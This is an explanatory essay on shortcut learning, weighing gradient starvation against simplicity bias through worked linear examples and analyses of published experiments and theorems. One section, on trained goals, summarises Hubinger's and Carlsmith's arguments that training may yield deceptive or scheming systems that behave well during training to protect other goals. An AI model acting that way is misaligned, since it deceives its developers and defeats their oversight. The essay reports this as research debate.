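# Learning speed, gradient starvation and complexity as explanations of which cue a neural network uses

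## Two explanations of why a network uses one cue and ignores another

Training data for a neural network usually contain several properties that each predict the correct label. A photograph of a duck, for example, shows a bill, feathers and usually water. A network trained on such data often relies mostly on one of these properties, which may not be the one its designers intended. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A network that recognises ducks by the water behind them does well on similar photographs but fails on a photograph of a duck in a car park.

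There are two main explanations of which cue a network uses. According to the complexity explanation, training ends at the simplest function that fits the data. According to the speed explanation, the network uses the cue it learns fastest, because once that cue classifies the training examples correctly, little error remains from which to learn a slower one. The two explanations often predict the same cue, so it has been hard to choose between them.

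### Cues, loss and gradient descent

Suppose that every training image shows either a red circle, labelled 1, or a blue square, labelled 0. Colour and shape each predict the label perfectly. Both are cues, meaning properties of the input that predict the label in the training data. If the intended task is to recognise shapes, then shape is the core cue, the one that defines the task, and colour is a shortcut cue, which gives the wrong label for a red square.

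*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. For instance, an object that covers more pixels is more available. When the shortcut cue was sufficiently more available than the core cue, the networks in the study favoured it even though it predicted the label less well. Predictivity therefore cannot fully explain which cue a network uses.

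For a two-class task, the network turns each image into a raw output score z, called the logit. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit into the probability that the label is 1. A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of 5 gives 99.3%. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. For a red circle, which has label 1, the loss is 0.69 at a logit of 0, about 0.007 at a logit of 5, and about 5 at a logit of −5.

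Training lowers the average loss, L, by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which is how much L would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, so a weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. The exact update rule is called the optimizer, and some optimizers rescale the step separately for each weight.

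This rule changes each weight only to the extent that the change would lower the loss at that moment, regardless of which cue the weight helps to detect. A colour detector and a shape detector can both bring the loss close to zero, since either can give red circles high logits and blue squares low ones. Something other than the fit to the training data must therefore determine which of the two functions the network learns.

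### Finding out which cue a network uses

A colour detector and a shape detector give the same outputs on every training image, so they have the same ordinary accuracy, and distinguishing them requires images on which the cues disagree. A network that answers 1 for a red square is following colour, and one that answers 0 is following shape. A set of such images is a conflict test, and a network's reliance on a cue is how closely its outputs follow that cue on the test.

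Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, turned this idea into a general design. Three colours and three shapes give nine combinations. The network trains only on the three "diagonal" ones, in which colour 1 goes with shape 1, colour 2 with shape 2 and colour 3 with shape 3. They then test it on all nine and score its answers twice, once against the colour labels and once against the shape labels. The two sets of labels agree on only three of the nine combinations, so a network that follows colour alone scores 100% on colour and 33% on shape, and no network can score 100% on both.

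The design gives every cue the same number of values and the same correlation with the label, so a preference for one cue cannot come from unbalanced classes or from that cue predicting the label better. On simple drawn objects, networks of several architectures strongly preferred colour. The design alone cannot explain this preference, which may arise because colour is simpler or because the networks learned it sooner.

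Other measures of reliance suit other data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replace one cue in each test input with a random value to break its link to the label. If accuracy on a balanced two-class task then drops to 50%, the network depended entirely on that cue. If the logits barely change, the network was ignoring it. When the cues are imperfect and correlated, even the statistically best classifier uses the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore compute how much more closely a network's decisions follow the shortcut cue than the core cue, subtract the same score for the best classifier, and count only the excess as bias.

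Which cue a network uses also depends on the data and the task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape tended to outweigh colour in maze-running agents. Evan Hubinger therefore overstated the case in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) when he said that a network trained on coloured shapes and then tested with the colours swapped always generalises by colour. TurnTrout, a commenter on the transcript, objected that image classifiers favour texture over shape because researchers train them on small crops, which preserve an object's texture but cut up its outline. Hubinger replied that the data and the inductive bias are both essential. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process settle on one solution rather than another when the data permit both. The competing-cue design holds the data fixed to reveal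 the inductive bias.

### The rival claims

The complexity explanation ranks candidate functions by their complexity, which does not depend on how training went. If the candidates are "answer 1 if the object is red" and "answer 1 if the object is round", training tends to end at the less complex of the two. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a strong version of this explanation, from work by Chris Mingard and collaborators. If gradient descent yields roughly the same distribution of functions as drawing random weights repeatedly until a draw fits the training data, then the fact that gradient descent builds a network step by step makes no difference to the result.

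Everything then depends on what complexity means, and Shah and colleagues complain that in earlier work "the precise notion of simplicity remains vague". Three measures recur:

- Description length is the length of the shortest description of a function in a fixed language or code.
- Parameter-space volume is the share of all weight settings that compute the function, and a larger share counts as simpler.
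- Weight norm is the overall size of the weights, so that a function counts as simpler if small weights are enough to compute it.

Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn functions with short descriptions because these functions occupy far more of the parameter space. Even if the ranking of functions by complexity is fixed, the data can still affect which cue a network uses. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), a learner uses a more complex function only when its better predictions of the labels make up for its longer description, which requires enough examples. A learner might therefore use a simple shortcut on a small data set and a more complex cue on a large one, and this explanation doesn't depend on which cue it learned first.

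According to the speed explanation, which cue a network uses depends on what happened during training. At the start, the logits are near zero, the loss is about 0.69 on every image, and the weights that could detect colour and shape both receive a useful gradient. If the colour weights grow faster, colour alone soon gives red circles a logit of 5 and blue squares a logit of −5. The loss on each image is then about 0.007, so even a perfect shape detector could lower it by no more than that, and gradient descent barely changes the shape weights. This loss of training signal is called gradient starvation. The explanation therefore relies on learning speed, which is how many training steps a network needs to use a cue well. Researchers normally measure it by training on that cue alone.

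The two explanations are easy to confuse because networks often learn simple functions early. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on correcting flawed human feedback, cites two findings as evidence of a single simplicity bias: networks fit less complex functions earlier in training, and simple functions take up more of the parameter space. The first finding fits the speed explanation at least as well as the complexity explanation.

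The two explanations differ on whether learning speed or complexity determines which cue the network uses. A defender of the speed explanation can accept that colour is simpler than shape and that the network learns it faster for that reason. Complexity then matters only through speed, so changing the speed alone should change which cue the network uses. A defender of the complexity explanation can accept that the network learned colour first but treat the order as a by-product, because the network would have ended up using colour even if it had learned shape first.

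### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make the same prediction in the ordinary case, where the simpler cue is also learned faster, so the useful experiments separate simplicity from learning speed. In the table, colour is the simpler cue and, before any intervention, the one learned faster.

| Intervention | Complexity explanation | Speed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the learning of colour without making it more complex | The network still ends up using colour, perhaps later | The network uses shape once shape is the faster cue |
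| Teach shape first, then add colour | With enough further training, the network moves to colour | The network keeps using shape, and colour receives little gradient |
| Change the optimizer | The choice stays the same, unless the complexity measure depends on the optimizer | The choice changes if the new optimizer reverses which cue is faster |

Fading the colour would slow its learning, as the first intervention requires, but would also increase the weight norm needed to use it. If the difference between red and blue pixel values shrinks to a tenth of its size, a simple linear detector needs weights ten times as large to produce the same logit, although the description of the rule hardly changes. A switch to shape would then count against description length as the explanation, but it is what we would expect if weight norm were the measure of complexity. Slowing the updates to the weights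 that carry colour, without changing the images, avoids this problem.

One way to teach shape first might be to start with grey images and add the colours later. But if the network is still using shape when the experiment stops, a defender of the complexity explanation can always reply that it needed more time to switch to colour.

Brown and Young's experiment has this difficulty. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, in one or two stages of 3 million steps each, and then offered them pairs of objects to see which they would approach. Features of the first goal still attracted agents after the second stage, even where the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have. Within the training time allowed, reversing the order of the stages could significantly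 change the agents' final preferences. Brown and Young consider these results consistent with gradient starvation, but note that they are also consistent with known plasticity effects, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning anything new.

Changing the optimizer is the weakest of the three tests. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) attributes inductive biases to the learning algorithm, including the optimizer, as well as to the architecture. A defender of the complexity explanation could therefore reply that the measure of simplicity changes with the optimizer. That reply is harder to make when simplicity is measured by volume, because the number of weight settings that produce a function doesn't depend on the optimizer. Shah and colleagues found an extreme preference for the simplest cue under several optimizers. This fits the complexity explanation, but it is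 evidence against the speed explanation only if the network learned the complex cue faster under at least one of those optimizers.

### Why the dispute matters for trained goals

Some arguments in AI alignment treat goals much as this dispute treats cues. Several goals may produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. If a fixed simplicity ranking determines which goal a network learns, one can compare the fully formed candidates and ignore the order of training. If early learning blocks later learning, the outcome depends on which goal forms first, and early intervention becomes more promising.

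Hubinger considers both low path dependence, where similar training runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happened early on, and high path dependence, where the result depends on the course of training. Under low path dependence, Hubinger argues, simplicity favours deceptive systems, which behave well in training only to protect some other long-term goal, because that goal can be much simpler than the one the developers intended. Hubinger also discusses a bias towards "speed", but this refers to computation when the finished system runs rather than how quickly it learns. Hubinger thinks low path dependence is slightly more likely but considers both cases plausible.

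Carlsmith guesses that the path of training matters, and thinks such scheming is more likely if it does. Carlsmith gives simplicity arguments little independent weight, because a capable system needs concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, so adopting one as a goal may require very few extra parameters.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is a more recent attempt to predict what drives trained systems, combining selection by reward with prior considerations such as simplicity. A stated limitation is that the model will not be very helpful if motivations turn out to be strongly path-dependent.

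## How a learned cue removes the gradient for a slower one

Gradient starvation follows from how cross-entropy loss weights training examples. The higher the probability the network assigns to an example's correct label, the less that example changes any of the network's weights, whichever cue produced that probability.

### One factor scales every weight's update

Take a single training example and let m be its logit counted towards the correct label, so that m = z when the label is 1 and m = −z when the label is 0. This quantity is the example's margin. In terms of m, the cross-entropy loss on the example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope is

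−1/(1 + e^m) = −q,

where q is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. A weight w can change the loss only by changing m. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent on this example therefore adds

η · q · ∂m/∂w

to the weight. The factor ∂m/∂w differs from weight to weight and measures how strongly the margin responds to each. In a linear model it is simply the input that the weight multiplies, with the sign reversed when the label is 0. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) accordingly describes the gradient of logistic regression as the prediction error scaled by the features. The factor q, by contrast, is the same for every weight in the network.

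The value of q falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Once colour alone has given a red circle a margin of 5, training on that circle changes the shape weights about 75 times less than at the start.

Examples that contradict the fast cue do not lose their gradient. If the training data include a few red squares, a network that relies on colour gives them a negative margin. Their q is then close to 1, so they contribute a larger gradient for learning shape than they did at the start. Starvation therefore occurs only when the fast cue is right on almost all the examples from which the network could learn the slow one.

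### Two cues in a linear model

Suppose each example consists of two numbers, x₁ = ±2 and x₂ = ±1, both positive when the label is 1 and both negative when it is 0. Each number is a perfect cue, and the two differ only in size. The model is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Every example has the same margin, m = 2w₁ + w₂, of which cue 1 contributes c₁ = 2w₁ and cue 2 contributes c₂ = w₂.

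If the steps are small, we can treat training as continuous, with one unit of time equal to 1/η steps. The weight w₁ then grows at rate 2q and w₂ at rate q. Cue 1's larger input makes its weight grow faster and also makes each unit of weight add more to the logit, so c₁ grows at rate 4q and c₂ at rate q.

First train on cue 2 alone. The margin is then c₂ itself, and

dc₂/dt = 1/(1 + e^(c₂)).

Moving the denominator to the left and integrating from zero gives

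c₂ + e^(c₂) − 1 = t.

Cue 2 reaches a contribution of 2 at t = 2 + e² − 1, or about 8.4. At that point the model is 88% confident.

Now train on both. Since c₁ always grows four times as fast as c₂, it is always four times as large, and m = 5c₂. The margin grows at a rate of 5q, so the same integration gives

m + e^m − 1 = 5t.

For cue 2 to contribute 2, the total margin must reach 10. This takes until t = (10 + e¹⁰ − 1)/5, or about 4,407, roughly 525 times as long as when the model trains on cue 2 alone.

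| Time | Total margin | From cue 1 | From cue 2 | q | Cue 2 if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 8.4 | 3.67 | 2.94 | 0.73 | 0.025 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 6.20 | 4.96 | 1.24 | 0.0020 | 4.57 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 6.81 | 1.70 | 0.00020 | 6.90 |
| 4,407 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.000045 | 8.39 |

Competition delays cue 1 by only about 30%. It needs 2.1 units of time to reach a contribution of 2 when alone and 2.7 with cue 2 present. A fourfold difference in speed therefore produces a 525-fold delay for cue 2.

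The delay grows exponentially with the ratio of the two speeds. If cue 1 had size 3, it would be nine times as fast as cue 2, and cue 2 would take until about time 48.5 million to contribute 2. Even two equal cues of size 1 delay each other, so that each contributes 2 at time 28.8 instead of 8.4.

Cue 2 is never completely blocked, however long the delay, because q is positive at every finite margin. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for linear models on data that some linear rule can classify perfectly. The weights grow forever, roughly as ŵ · ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Here ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the two-cue example ŵ is (0.4, 0.2), so the weight on cue 2 keeps growing, roughly as 0.2 ln t.

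### Large cues are fast and also need small weights

The example shows how starvation works but gives no reason to prefer the speed explanation. In a conflict test with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the logit is c₁ − c₂. This is positive from the first step, so the model follows cue 1 throughout training. The smallest weights that fit the data also favour cue 1 by four to one, so learning speed and weight norm predict the same proportions at every moment of training.

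A simulation by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, has a similar ambiguity. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a core cue of size 1 that perfectly predicted the label, a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The model scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had classified every training example correctly, with a training loss of around 10⁻⁹, so it had not simply stopped at a poor fit.

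Puli and colleagues attribute the result to the solution that training tends towards. They prove that, with a large enough shortcut, few enough exceptions and enough noise inputs, the smallest weights that fit the data use the shortcut for most examples and memorise noise to fit the exceptions. They made the shortcut large so that the model would learn it first, as networks often do. But the large size also lets the model use the shortcut with a small weight norm, so we cannot tell from this simulation which of the two effects matters.

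Changing the order of training separates the effect of learning speed from the preference for the smallest-norm solution. In the two-cue example, if the model trains on cue 2 alone until that cue contributes 5 to the margin, this first stage takes about 152 units of time. When cue 1 is then added, the margin is already 5, so q is only 0.0067. Cue 1 still grows four times as fast as cue 2, but it takes about another 123,000 units to overtake it. Until then, the model follows cue 2 on the conflict test. A training run of ordinary length would end with the model relying on the cue it learned first, as the speed explanation predicts, while a run of unlimited length would end with the smallest-norm solution.

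*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a case in which the smallest-norm solution does not use the shortcut. Both cues are binary. The core cue always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it on most examples. The first steps of gradient descent increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to its correlation with the label. Later steps could correct this, but by then the gradients have shrunk. The shortcut's contribution to the output, relative to the core cue's, declines only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, and it declines more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

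In the two-cue equations, with both cues of size 1 and 90% agreement, the shortcut's weight settles near 1.1 while the core weight keeps growing. At about time 98,000, the shortcut is still a tenth as strong as the core cue. The model follows the core cue whenever the two conflict at their normal sizes, but a greatly enlarged shortcut would outweigh it.

The same paper reports a test of the effect in neural networks. In the initial data set, a coloured line or an added image channel agrees with the label exactly half the time. Copying the images on which it agrees, until they outnumber the others ten to one, makes this shortcut predictive. In a linear model, the copies do not change the smallest-norm solution. Networks trained with the copies still relied more on the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. This is better evidence that training dynamics have an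 effect than the simulation with the oversized shortcut, although it concerns how often a cue appears rather than how fast a network learns that cue in isolation.

### The paper that named gradient starvation

The term "gradient starvation" comes from a 2018 paper by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which applies it to cues that differ in frequency. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) credits that paper and defines the term more formally. Under its definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second.

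Its network has one hidden layer and two classes. Every example of class 1 contains a common feature, and a fraction f of them also contain a rare feature. Neither feature ever appears in class 2, so either one is enough to identify class 1. Let α be the strength with which the hidden layer detects the common feature, β the strength for the rare one, and v the positive output weight that turns detection into logit. With both features scaled to length 1, the strengths grow at the rates

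α′ = f · v/(1 + e^(v(α+β))) + (1 − f) · v/(1 + e^(vα))

β′ = f · v/(1 + e^(v(α+β))).

Each fraction is v times the probability of the wrong label. A share f of the examples have both features and strengthen both detectors, while the rest strengthen only the common one. Because α is in the denominator of β′, the network learns the rare feature more slowly as it learns the common one.

The main result, Theorem 6.1, bounds how confident the network can be about an input that contains only the rare feature. The proof has four steps:

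1. Since β is positive, e^(vα) is smaller than e^(v(α+β)). The second term of α′ is therefore at least (1 − f) · v/(1 + e^(v(α+β))), which equals β′ · (1 − f)/f.
2. The first term of α′ equals β′. Adding the two gives α′ ≥ β′/f.
3. If α starts out at least 1/f times as large as β, it stays so, and β never exceeds f · α.
4. Training stops when the network gives class 1 a probability of 1 − δ on inputs with only the common feature. At that point vα = ln((1 − δ)/δ), so the logit for the rare feature, vβ, is at most f times this number.

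The probability of class 1 for an input with only the rare feature is therefore at most

1/(1 + e^(−f · ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

If the common feature gives a confidence of 99.99%, its logit is 9.21. A rare feature that appears in 10% of the examples then has a logit of at most 0.92, which corresponds to a confidence of 72%.

| Confidence on the common feature | Rare feature in 50% of examples | In 20% | In 10% | In 1% |
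|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | at most 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | at most 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

Rarity slows the learning of the rare feature, but most of the shortfall in these figures comes from sharing the error with the common feature. When v is held at 1 and f is 10%, rarity slows the rare feature's learning tenfold. If both strengths start at zero and training runs until the common feature reaches 99.99%, the equations put the rare feature at about 66%. If the rare feature were the only one in the data, still appearing in one example in ten, it would reach 99.9% in the same time.

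As in the linear example, this is a delay, because the bound rises towards 100% as training continues. The rise is slow. At f = 10%, the bound for the rare feature reaches 99% only when the odds on the common one reach about 10²⁰ to 1.

The theorem depends on strong simplifications. Tachet des Combes and colleagues treat each class as a single point and assume that each hidden neuron responds to only one of the classes from the start. Step 3 also gives the common feature a head start. A version in their appendix drops this condition and adds to the bound a correction that is small when the initial weights are small.

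The theorem also doesn't rule out a complexity explanation. The two features are equally simple in themselves, since each is a single direction in the input, but they don't fit the data equally well. A rule that uses only the common feature fits all the data, while one that uses only the rare feature misclassifies 90% of class 1 when f is 10%. The simplest function that fits the data would therefore also use only the common feature.

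### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested their idea on 25,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They compressed every cat picture's pixel values into the darker half of the brightness range and every dog picture's into the brighter half. They trained a standard deep image classifier on the altered pictures without regularization (any added pressure towards smaller weights or simpler solutions).

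The network classified 100% of the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones, which is worse than guessing. The training pictures still contained the whiskers, ears and outlines that distinguish cats from dogs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues concluded that brightness, the most frequent feature, had starved the others of gradient.

The experiment shows that the network came to depend on brightness and failed to learn a usable alternative. It cannot show why, because brightness had several advantages at once. Brightness was present in every picture, whereas any particular detail of an animal appears in only some. A network can probably learn it within a few steps, because every pixel carries it. The rule is also about as simple as an image rule can be, since it only requires averaging the pixels and comparing the result with a threshold. The complexity explanation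 would therefore have predicted the same result without reference to gradients.

To support starvation specifically, the experiment would also have needed to measure how fast the same network learns cats and dogs without the brightness cue, and whether the gradient for the other features shrank once the network had learned brightness. The untouched photographs are also an imperfect test, because they do not pair each animal with the brightness used for the other in training, as pictures of bright cats and dark dogs would. They also have about twice the contrast of the training pictures, which may have caused some of the errors.

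### A lead first, then suppression

A more recent paper, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), proves that starvation occurs in a less simplified network and separates it from the lead the shortcut gains beforehand. Each input has d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR rule), so neither value predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut and agrees with the label on nearly all examples. The network has one hidden layer, and both its layers train together on logistic loss.

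At first all the logits are close to zero, and q is close to one half everywhere. The detectors for XOR and the shortcut grow by a similar percentage per step, and neither suppresses the other. But the shortcut also receives a constant push at each step, about √d times as large as the corresponding push for XOR, which gives it a large lead.

Starvation comes only in the second phase. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's expression for the gradient, each example's contribution is multiplied by the probability of the wrong label, the same q as above. Their upper limit on the growth of the XOR detector shrinks exponentially as the shortcut increases the average margin. By the end, accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and close to zero where it disagrees. This happens even with roughly as much training data as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there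 is no shortcut.

The proof works only if the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as d grows. If the share stays constant, the exceptions eventually push the shortcut's weight back down, which weakens the suppression.

Starvation explains why a cue that has fallen behind stays behind, but not why the other cue got ahead. Simplicity may well be the reason, since the shortcut here is a linear function of the input and XOR is a quadratic one. A cue's size or frequency can also create a lead, and the number of layers affects how far the speeds differ.

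### Other losses

The factor q comes from the cross-entropy loss. Other losses weight the examples differently, and in the two-cue example the choice of loss determines whether learning of cue 2 is delayed or permanently stalled.

Under squared error, where the loss on an example is ½(1 − m)², the shared factor is the remaining error, 1 − m. It reaches zero at a finite margin, m = 1, where more training changes nothing. As the total margin approaches this value, cue 1's contribution approaches 0.8 and cue 2's approaches 0.2. If cue 2 were trained alone, its contribution would approach 1.

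The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), gives every example full weight until its margin m reaches 1 and no weight afterwards. The two-cue model reaches that margin at time 0.2, again with contributions of 0.8 and 0.2, and then stops learning.

| Loss | Shared factor | Cue 2 alone | Cue 2 with cue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1/(1 + e^m), never zero | Grows without limit, roughly as ln t | Grows without limit, roughly as (ln 5t)/5 |
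| Squared error | 1 − m, zero at a margin of 1 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0.2 |
| Hinge | 1 below a margin of 1, then 0 | Stops at 1 | Stops at 0.2 |

The order of training therefore has a more lasting effect under squared error and hinge loss. If cue 2 has already brought every margin to 1 when cue 1 appears, cue 1 receives no gradient, and the model keeps using cue 2 indefinitely.

Research on conditioning in animals describes the same two patterns, called overshadowing and blocking. In the model of *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024), overshadowing occurs when two stimuli appear together from the start. They share one association, and neither becomes as strong a predictor as it would alone. Blocking occurs when the model fully learns one stimulus before the second appears, and then does not learn the second.

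Squared error does remove interference between uncorrelated inputs, because the average gradient for w₂ then depends on w₁ only through the correlation between x₁ and x₂. Under cross-entropy, q depends non-linearly on the total margin, so even uncorrelated inputs can interfere. *Gradient Starvation* gives this as a reason why earlier theories, most of which used squared error, do not carry over easily to networks trained on cross-entropy. However, switching to squared error does little to reduce interference between two perfect cues, because they are always correlated with each other.

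Tachet des Combes and colleagues also analysed hinge loss. They found that their network reached a required confidence much sooner than under cross-entropy, because its logit grew exponentially until learning stopped. But they proved the bound on rare features only for cross-entropy, so their paper does not show whether hinge loss would help or hinder learning of the rare feature.

Another option is to keep cross-entropy and compensate for the shrinking gradient with larger steps. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that, for linear models with the closely related exponential loss, increasing the step size this way speeds up convergence to the smallest-norm direction from a rate of 1/ln t to ln t/√t. In the two-cue example, larger steps would bring cue 2 to a contribution of 2 far earlier than time 4,407. Cue 1 would still contribute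 8 by then, because the larger step multiplies both updates equally, so the answer on the conflict test would be the same. The optimizer would have to treat the two weights differently to change the proportions. For instance, if it moved both by equal amounts, cue 1 would lead by two to one instead of four to one.

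## What the formal theory of gradient starvation proves

The calculations so far concern linear models and networks with one hidden layer. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks of any depth, strengthening one feature of the data can lower the trained network's response to another. However, the theorem compares the solutions at which training ends and does not consider the order in which the network learned the features.

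### A wide network as a linear model

Networks are hard to analyse because each weight's effect on the output depends on the other weights, which change during training. In the limit of very wide layers, there are so many weights that each one has to move only slightly to fit the data. Its effect on the output therefore stays almost the same, and the output is a linear function of the weight changes.

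The vector φᵢ lists how much the logit of training example i responds to a small change in each weight at the start of training, and θ lists the changes training has made to the weights. The logit, measured from its starting value, is then φᵢ · θ, which is a linear model with φᵢ in place of the input. The dot product φᵢ · φⱼ measures how far a training step on example j moves the logit of example i, and the table of all these dot products is called the neural tangent kernel.

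Because the lists φᵢ stay fixed, a network in this limit cannot build new detectors and can only change how much it relies on quantities it already computes with its random starting weights. Pezeshki and colleagues accept this restriction for the sake of the mathematics, but they ran all their experiments on ordinary networks outside the limit, so the experiments do not test the theory in the setting where its proof holds.

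### Features, strengths and responses

Let the two labels be +1 and −1. Multiply each φᵢ by its label yᵢ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into perpendicular components, writes this matrix as USVᵀ. *Gradient Starvation* bases its definitions on the three factors:

- A feature is a column of V, which is a direction in the space of weight changes.
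- The strength sⱼ of feature j is the matching singular value. It is larger if the feature is larger in each example or appears in more of them.
- The entry Uᵢⱼ is the amount of feature j in example i. A positive entry means that the feature points to the correct label.
- The response zⱼ is sⱼ times the component of θ along feature j. The margin of example i is the sum of Uᵢⱼzⱼ over all the features.

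Feature i starves feature j if dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0, where the star marks the value at the end of training.

These features are not the same as cues. In the earlier two-cue model, every example multiplied by its label is (2, 1), so the matrix has only one feature, which combines both cues, and there is no second feature for it to starve. More generally, the columns of U are perpendicular to each other, and two columns with only positive entries cannot be perpendicular, so no two features can both point to the correct label on every example. If colour and shape each classify every training image correctly, the theory cannot describe them as two competing features.

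Hermann and colleagues make a different objection, that strength "confounds predictivity and availability". This is true when the cues depend on the label, but not quite right for a fixed set of inputs. With fixed inputs, changing a label only reverses the sign of one row, which leaves every strength the same, and how well a feature predicts the label appears in U instead. To see how strength mixes the two when the cues depend on the label, suppose a linear model receives two cues of size 1, and each independently agrees with the label on 90% of examples. The squared strength of the direction they share, divided by the number of examples, is 1.64. Making both cues perfectly predictive would raise it to 2, but so would making both about 10% larger, which changes only their availability.

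### Theorem 2 and its conditions

The theorem concerns cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weight changes:

Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The penalty, known as ridge regularization or weight decay, gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. To find that minimum, Pezeshki and colleagues replace the unknown weights with one unknown number αᵢ for each example:

1. For any α between 0 and 1, the cross-entropy at margin m is at least H(α) − αm, where H(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). The two are equal when α = 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability of the wrong label, called q above.
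2. For fixed values of α, the best weight changes are θ = (1/λ) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢφᵢ. Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to its remaining error.
3. Substituting this θ leaves a problem in the α's alone, called the dual form. At its solution, ln((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) = (1/λ) Σⱼ yᵢyⱼ(φᵢ · φⱼ)αⱼ. The left side is the margin of example i.
4. The response to feature j is then zⱼ* = (sⱼ²/λ) Σᵢ Uᵢⱼαᵢ.

To solve the third equation by hand, they also replace ln(1 − α) with −α, which is accurate once the network classifies the examples confidently.

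If each feature appears in only one example, the equations separate and no feature affects another. Theorem 2 adds a small overlap δ to this case. There are two examples and two features. Example 1 contains mostly feature 1, and example 2 contains mostly feature 2. For small δ,

m₁ ≈ z₁ − δz₂

m₂ ≈ z₂ + δz₁

z₂* ≈ (s₂²/λ)(α₂ − δα₁).

The theorem states that if s₁ is greater than s₂, then increasing s₁ lowers z₂*. Strengthening feature 1 increases its response z₁, which raises the margin of example 2. This reduces the remaining error α₂, so example 2 contributes less to learning feature 2. The error α₁ also falls, which partly offsets this effect because example 1 slightly opposes the learning of feature 2. The offset is smaller than the first effect when s₁ is greater than s₂, since example 1 then has less remaining error to reduce.

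The effect also depends on the sign of the overlap. If feature 1 pointed to the wrong label on example 2, strengthening feature 1 would raise the response to feature 2. This matches the earlier finding that examples that contradict the fast cue keep their gradient.

Theorem 2 gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Solving the equations numerically, without the approximations, gives the following responses to feature 2 when s₂ = 1 and λ = 0.01:

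| Overlap δ | s₁ = 1 | s₁ = 2 | s₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

With an overlap of 0.1, making feature 1 four times as strong lowers the response to feature 2 by only 5%. With an overlap of 0.6, which Pezeshki and colleagues use in a two-example demonstration, the same increase lowers the response by almost half. But the proof assumes a small overlap, so it does not cover this case, in which starvation is severe.

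### The two-moons experiment

The main illustration in *Gradient Starvation* is a toy task with two crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. The network had one hidden layer of 500 units. In the first arrangement, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both each point's horizontal position and its vertical position.

Pezeshki and colleagues then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between the classes. The network now relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Its response to one feature rose while its response to another fell. The training loss was close to zero, but the boundary ran very near some of the points, so a small disturbance to those points could change the network's answer.

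Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large logits, brought back the curved boundary. The boundary did not return with longer training, weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalization (rescaling the activity of hidden units), the Adam optimizer or a different architecture.

Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that horizontal position had removed the gradient for vertical position. The complexity explanation predicts the same result, because a straight boundary is simpler than a curved one but fits the data only in the second arrangement. The failure of longer training is consistent with both explanations. A network that had settled on the simplest solution would not be expected to change, but starvation can also delay the learning of a cue for far longer than any practical training run. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would have to slow the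 learning of horizontal position while leaving the straight boundary available.

### An end point instead of a race

There are two ways to explain why a trained network relies on a cue. An end-point explanation identifies a property of the solution that training approaches, such as a small weight norm. A path explanation identifies something that happened during training, such as which cue the network learned first. The speed explanation is a path explanation, but Theorem 2 is about the solution that training approaches.

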